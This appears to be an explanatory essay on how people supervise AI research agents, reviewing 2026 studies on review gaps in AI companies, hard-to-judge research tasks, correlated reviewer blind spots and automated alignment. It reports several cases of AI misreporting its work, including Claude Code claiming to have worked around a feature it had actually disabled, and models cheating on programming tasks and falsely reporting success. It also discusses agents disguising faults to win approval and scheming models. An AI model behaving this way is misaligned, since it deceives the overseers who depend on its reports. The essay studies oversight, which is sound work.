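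Some systems decide when to ask for human input. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes one that pauses when the question is ambiguous, when the possible next steps conflict or when further work would add little. Liu and colleagues' system can pause when it is uncertain, and it learns to ask less often at stages where the researcher usually approves. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, the system would ask less often at stages where the researcher had stopped paying attention. It would also have no reason to ask about a wrong result if it was confident in that result.

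However often people check on an agent, the record should include their input so that readers can see how much of the result depended on it. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials research, logs human decisions alongside the agent's own, including nine approvals at decision points in its case study. The record in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) shows how little input a long project may need. After the initial brief, the researchers pointed out that progress had levelled off and asked for structural changes instead of more tuning. They also made the agent read its full research log at the start of each session.

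### Review inside an AI company

In a large organisation, several people share the work of supervision, and some of it may be nobody's responsibility. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in companies where agents write the company's own code. They applied three safety-analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic company they pieced together from public documents.

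Carlucci and colleagues are concerned that reviewers receive the agent's explanation together with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging what the code does. They argue that this can happen to careful reviewers too, so more time would not solve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites similar research, which found that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. A supervisor can avoid some of this by looking at the raw results and writing down a verdict before opening the agent's report.

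The number of code changes also grows while reviewers' attention stays fixed. According to the public documents, people at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries of agent activity a week, and OpenAI's monitoring takes about 30 minutes to produce a review. Because of that delay, a warning can arrive after a reviewer has accepted the change. Over months, agents also write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use as a standard, so an agent's consistent mistakes can become part of that standard.

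Carlucci and colleagues also found four tasks with no named owner in the public documents: maintaining access rules, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents name one official who can widen a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can narrow it again. The companies may have assigned these tasks internally.

Carlucci and colleagues derived the effect of the agent's explanation on reviewers from their model of the company and state that they have not confirmed it in practice, though Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* presents it as fact. Companies could test for the effect by giving some reviewers the code without the explanation and comparing how many planted faults each group finds. The gaps in responsibility are easier to fix. Before a run starts, the plant-disease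 laboratory can write down who may stop it, who may change the metric and who will sign the report.

### An agenda for guiding agents

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a 2026 research agenda, asks how people can understand and direct the work of many agents at once. It distinguishes research with a defined goal, such as a target score, from exploratory research, which has a direction but no known endpoint. Exploratory research is harder to supervise because no score shows when it has gone off course, and one early error can invalidate everything that builds on it. The supervisor also has to compare many lines of work and decide which to drop.

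The agenda proposes infrastructure that keeps verifiable records, interfaces that present them clearly, and frameworks for reasoning about what agents are doing. It also calls for user studies of which tools help and research on how many agents one person can manage. So far it offers questions and anecdotes rather than results. In one, Claude Code reported that it had gotten around a feature, and the author discovered several turns later that it had simply switched the feature off. The author also tends to accept one of the next steps an agent suggests, and thinks it might help to put the box for a different instruction at the top of the list.

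A researcher who commented on the agenda had different problems with agents, which kept returning to standard techniques. About a quarter of the time, the researcher had to send them back to the project's own documentation. The agents also scaled up experiments too early and turned single findings into general rules. Asking them to report data without interpreting it reduced the last two problems.

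Another commenter questioned whether the agenda is needed, since tools designed around the failures of current models may soon be obsolete, and agents with good judgement and honest reports would need no special tools. The commenter added that departing from the original goal can be the point of research if the agent finds something more important. The author replied that the agenda is meant to find lasting principles rather than particular tools, and conceded that the argument is weaker if agents are as capable and aligned as people. But the author doubts that this will happen soon, and thinks nobody can yet tell when it has.

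The commenter's point is sound but incomplete, because a supervisor can't simply assume good judgement and honesty. Checking for them takes records and independent tests. Honest agents can also be wrong, as the wheat agent was about the blue tray.

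## Research whose results no score can settle

A few hundred photographs from farms would expose the classifier's reliance on the blue tray, because each label is either right or wrong. Other questions have no such test. Suppose the plant-disease laboratory asks an agent whether to spend the next five years on diagnosis by phone or on breeding rust-resistant wheat. The agent can collect evidence and write a persuasive recommendation, but no held-out data can show whether the recommendation is right. A panel of experienced plant scientists could also approve it and be wrong.

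Choosing a research programme is a hard-to-judge task, because no score can settle whether the choice was right and people may misjudge the result. An outcome-gradable task, such as measuring a classifier's accuracy, can be settled by a score on held-out data.

A task can be easy to judge even if it has no score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that people easily recognise a picture of a bus, though it is difficult to specify what makes it one. A task that has a score may still not be outcome-gradable. In Arcadia Impact's blog-post task, for example, the scores came from language models that could rate the same text very differently.

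An entire field of experts can be wrong about a hard question. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Physicists abandoned this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

### Judgement inside ordinary experiments

Most projects mix the two kinds of task, often within one step. The code for a new experiment helps decide what the experiment measures, and usually nobody has a correct answer to compare it with, unlike in a programming competition, where hidden tests settle whether a solution works. Bowkis and colleagues are therefore too generous when they list writing code for an experiment among the tasks with clear criteria for success. In the wheat project, the code determines which photographs count as unreadable and whether five pictures of one leaf stay together. If the automatic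 tests only check that the data flow through without errors, the program can pass them whatever the agent decides on these two points.

Bowkis and colleagues partly concede this, noting that tasks that seem clear-cut involve many judgement calls about details. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret the model's responses.

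Rerunning the experiment and fixing whatever looks wrong can leave the results biased, because people tend to investigate disappointing results more than pleasing ones. Suppose the code has ten errors, five that raise the new method's score and five that lower it. If the researchers fix four that lower the score and only one that raises it, four of the five remaining errors favour the new method. Someone who reads and understands the code can find both kinds. The agent's own documentation is not an independent check, since it can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. A supervisor who can't read all the code should start with the parts that select and split the data and compute the score.

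### Two open questions given to agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that no score can settle. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

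The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. The papers still scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Before the study, nine of eleven specialist colleagues had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agent tested six statistics, found no advantage from using the model's internals, and treated this as evidence that the internals hold no useful signal. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Even if all the agent's measurements were correct, the conclusion would not follow, because six failures are weak evidence about statistics that weren't tested.

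The other agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An AI reviewer had already raised many of the graders' objections, including the one about the six statistics. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

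Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so honest reporting did not prevent the failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders also had their own answers to the questions. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused the failures.

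Ordinary peer review would not be much more reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

### How sound-looking research can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. Their argument has five steps:

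1. The assessment depends on hard-to-judge tasks. Nobody can safely let a powerful model loose where it could do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.
2. Human approval doesn't show that this work is correct. If people systematically miss some errors, agents trained to win their approval will tend to make those errors.
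3. Errors in agents' research will probably be harder to find than errors in human research. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more work than people can check and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. They also share training data and often the same model, so their errors may be more correlated than people's.
4. Even correct studies can produce a wrong assessment if whoever combines them treats them as more independent than they are.
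5. Trial and error can't be relied on to correct the assessment, because the mistake may become visible only after people have deployed a dangerous model.

They conclude that people could become confident in a badly wrong assessment even if no agent intended harm. To prevent this, agents would have to do hard-to-judge tasks reliably on the first try.

The first step is the most secure and applies well beyond AI safety. The evidence for the third is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite impossible programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These figures show that agents make serious errors, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They also give a plausible example of an unfamiliar mistake, in which an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to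 the model being tested.

Training research agents on reviewers' approval can improve their research while making review less effective. Suppose 100 draft studies contain ten obvious faults and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones, missing nine in all. If training removes each kind of fault at the rate reviewers catch it, one obvious and eight subtle faults remain. The reviewers' overall catch rate then falls from 55% to 28%, but they miss only about 6.5 faults because there are fewer to catch.

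The result is worse if agents learn to disguise faults instead of avoiding them. If half of the nine obvious faults that training removed came back as subtle ones, reviewers would miss about ten, more than before. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a drop in objections whether the work has improved.

The fifth step depends on the stakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how directly feedback measures the real outcome and how safe that feedback is to obtain. When a wrong conclusion would be easy to reverse, a small trial is often better than another round of review. The plant-disease laboratory, for example, can try its app on ten farms and withdraw it if it fails.

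### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it in

0.2⁵ = 0.032%

of cases, or about one in 3,000. If all five share one blind spot that accounts for all their misses, they miss the same faults, and the fault gets past the whole panel 20% of the time. Each reviewer is as good as before, but the panel is no better than one of them.

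A partial overlap in what reviewers miss is nearly as harmful. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of faults, including the same 5% that none of them can see, and they miss the rest independently. All five then miss a fault about 5% of the time, more than 150 times as often as fully independent reviewers would. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 5%.

A supervisor can look for such overlap by planting 200 faults and giving them to two reviewers separately. If each reviewer misses 20% independently, they should have about eight missed faults in common. With the 5% blind spot, they would have about 15 in common. This test can't reveal a blind spot that the supervisor shares, because the supervisor wouldn't think to plant those faults.

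The same problem affects whole bodies of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper reports a result three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the assessor treats the papers as independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, which leaves a 0.002% chance that it is unsafe.

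Now suppose that, with all the results in, the theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence about whether the model is safe. The chance that the model is unsafe would then still be 50% if the theory is wrong, so the overall chance is at least 10% × 50% = 5%. That is about 3,000 times the first estimate, even though no paper contains an error.

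People also share assumptions, as the aether shows, so their errors can be correlated too. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect more correlation among agents but don't measure the difference. Their argument concerns errors people can't see, so it still applies if people keep evaluating the important results for some time and adjust the agents' instructions when they notice a repeated error. Most small judgement calls probably have little effect on the conclusion, but the supervisor still has to find out which ones matter.

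In practice, a supervisor should ask what single mistake would invalidate several results at once, as the blue tray could in the wheat project.

### Training on easier tasks

If people can't reliably grade the hard task, they could train agents on a related task with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design better ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

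This remedy needs evidence that skill at the easy task reliably goes with skill at the hard one, which is difficult to get when nobody can grade the hard one. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts what carries over or a better way to judge the hard task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that only experts can judge, or on finished research projects too recent for the model to have seen. In both cases, the answer can be checked afterwards.

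The weak-to-strong study is a partial test. Its best method carried over much better to mathematics than to programming, and Wen and colleagues observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular data and models used. The researchers could measure this only because they had the correct labels.

AI seems to be worse at choosing research questions than at designing studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They also mention broader analyses, according to which AI's "experimental research taste" already exceeds a human expert baseline. AI's research judgement has evidently improved in some respects, but how it compares with people's depends on which kind of judgement is tested.

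### Splitting a judgement into parts

The other remedy is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues say that such methods need parts that are each easier to judge than the whole, and a sound way to put the parts back together. They argue that existing methods don't meet the second requirement for safety assessments, because these methods don't satisfactorily handle parts that are uncertain and correlated.

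The laboratory's funding question shows why recombining the answers is difficult. Data can help a supervisor answer separately how accurate the app is on farms, how many farmers would use it and how long resistant wheat stays resistant. Someone must still decide how much weight each answer deserves, and the answers may share an assumption, for example that the fungus will spread in the next decade as it did in the last.

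*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), the benchmark of follow-up papers, applies a simpler form of decomposition. Scientists at US national laboratories proposed unpublished research directions and listed conditions that any adequate paper had to meet. The paper reports that none of the 135 submissions met them all. Such a list makes it easier to reject a bad paper, but meeting every condition doesn't prove that a paper is good, because it can still have a fault that nobody listed.

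The reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggest that finding faults may be easier than judging how serious they are. The AI reviewer identified many of the right objections, but neither it nor the agents established which ones were fatal. The study didn't test debate or any other formal decomposition method. It also can't show how well the AI reviewer distinguishes good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad. A supervisor can at least ask a reviewer to name the one objection that would overturn the conclusion, and have the agent resolve it before the rest.

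Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of evidence to combine. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the whole body from those studies, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. People could read the smaller set properly. But the studies could score perfectly while reproducing errors, because the score measures only how well they convey the original conclusions.

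### The case for working on what can be measured

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding from their results that automating research on outcome-gradable problems is already practical. Handing well-specified problems to agents frees people to spend time on vaguer, riskier ones. The ten-failures study supports the claim that agents can do the well-specified work. *Alignment is not solved*, a post on alignment research at Anthropic, also reports that Claude writes almost all the research code, but warns that tasks such as applying research taste may become the bottleneck.

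Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that much alignment research is experimental and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to check, because often people can test it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith expects automated experimental work to help a great deal with automating the rest. On this view, people can delegate some research before they have solved the whole problem of judgement.

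That is a good argument for delegating measurable work, but it doesn't remove the difficulty Bowkis and colleagues describe. If the bottleneck moves to designing evaluations, that work is also hard to judge, because no score shows whether a metric measures what people want. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a method for a production system also has to suit the hardware and existing software, which their metric ignored. They also expect agents rewarded only for outcomes to produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

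In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This matters for forecasts that AI will rapidly improve itself, because most of the tests behind them use tasks with verifiable answers. The study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, supports the claim that there is a gap, but it can't show that the gap is growing because it measured open-ended research at only one time.

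Agents can also struggle on problems with a measurable target, because a score measures their progress without giving them the ideas they need. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best result achieved only 15% of the published method's gain.
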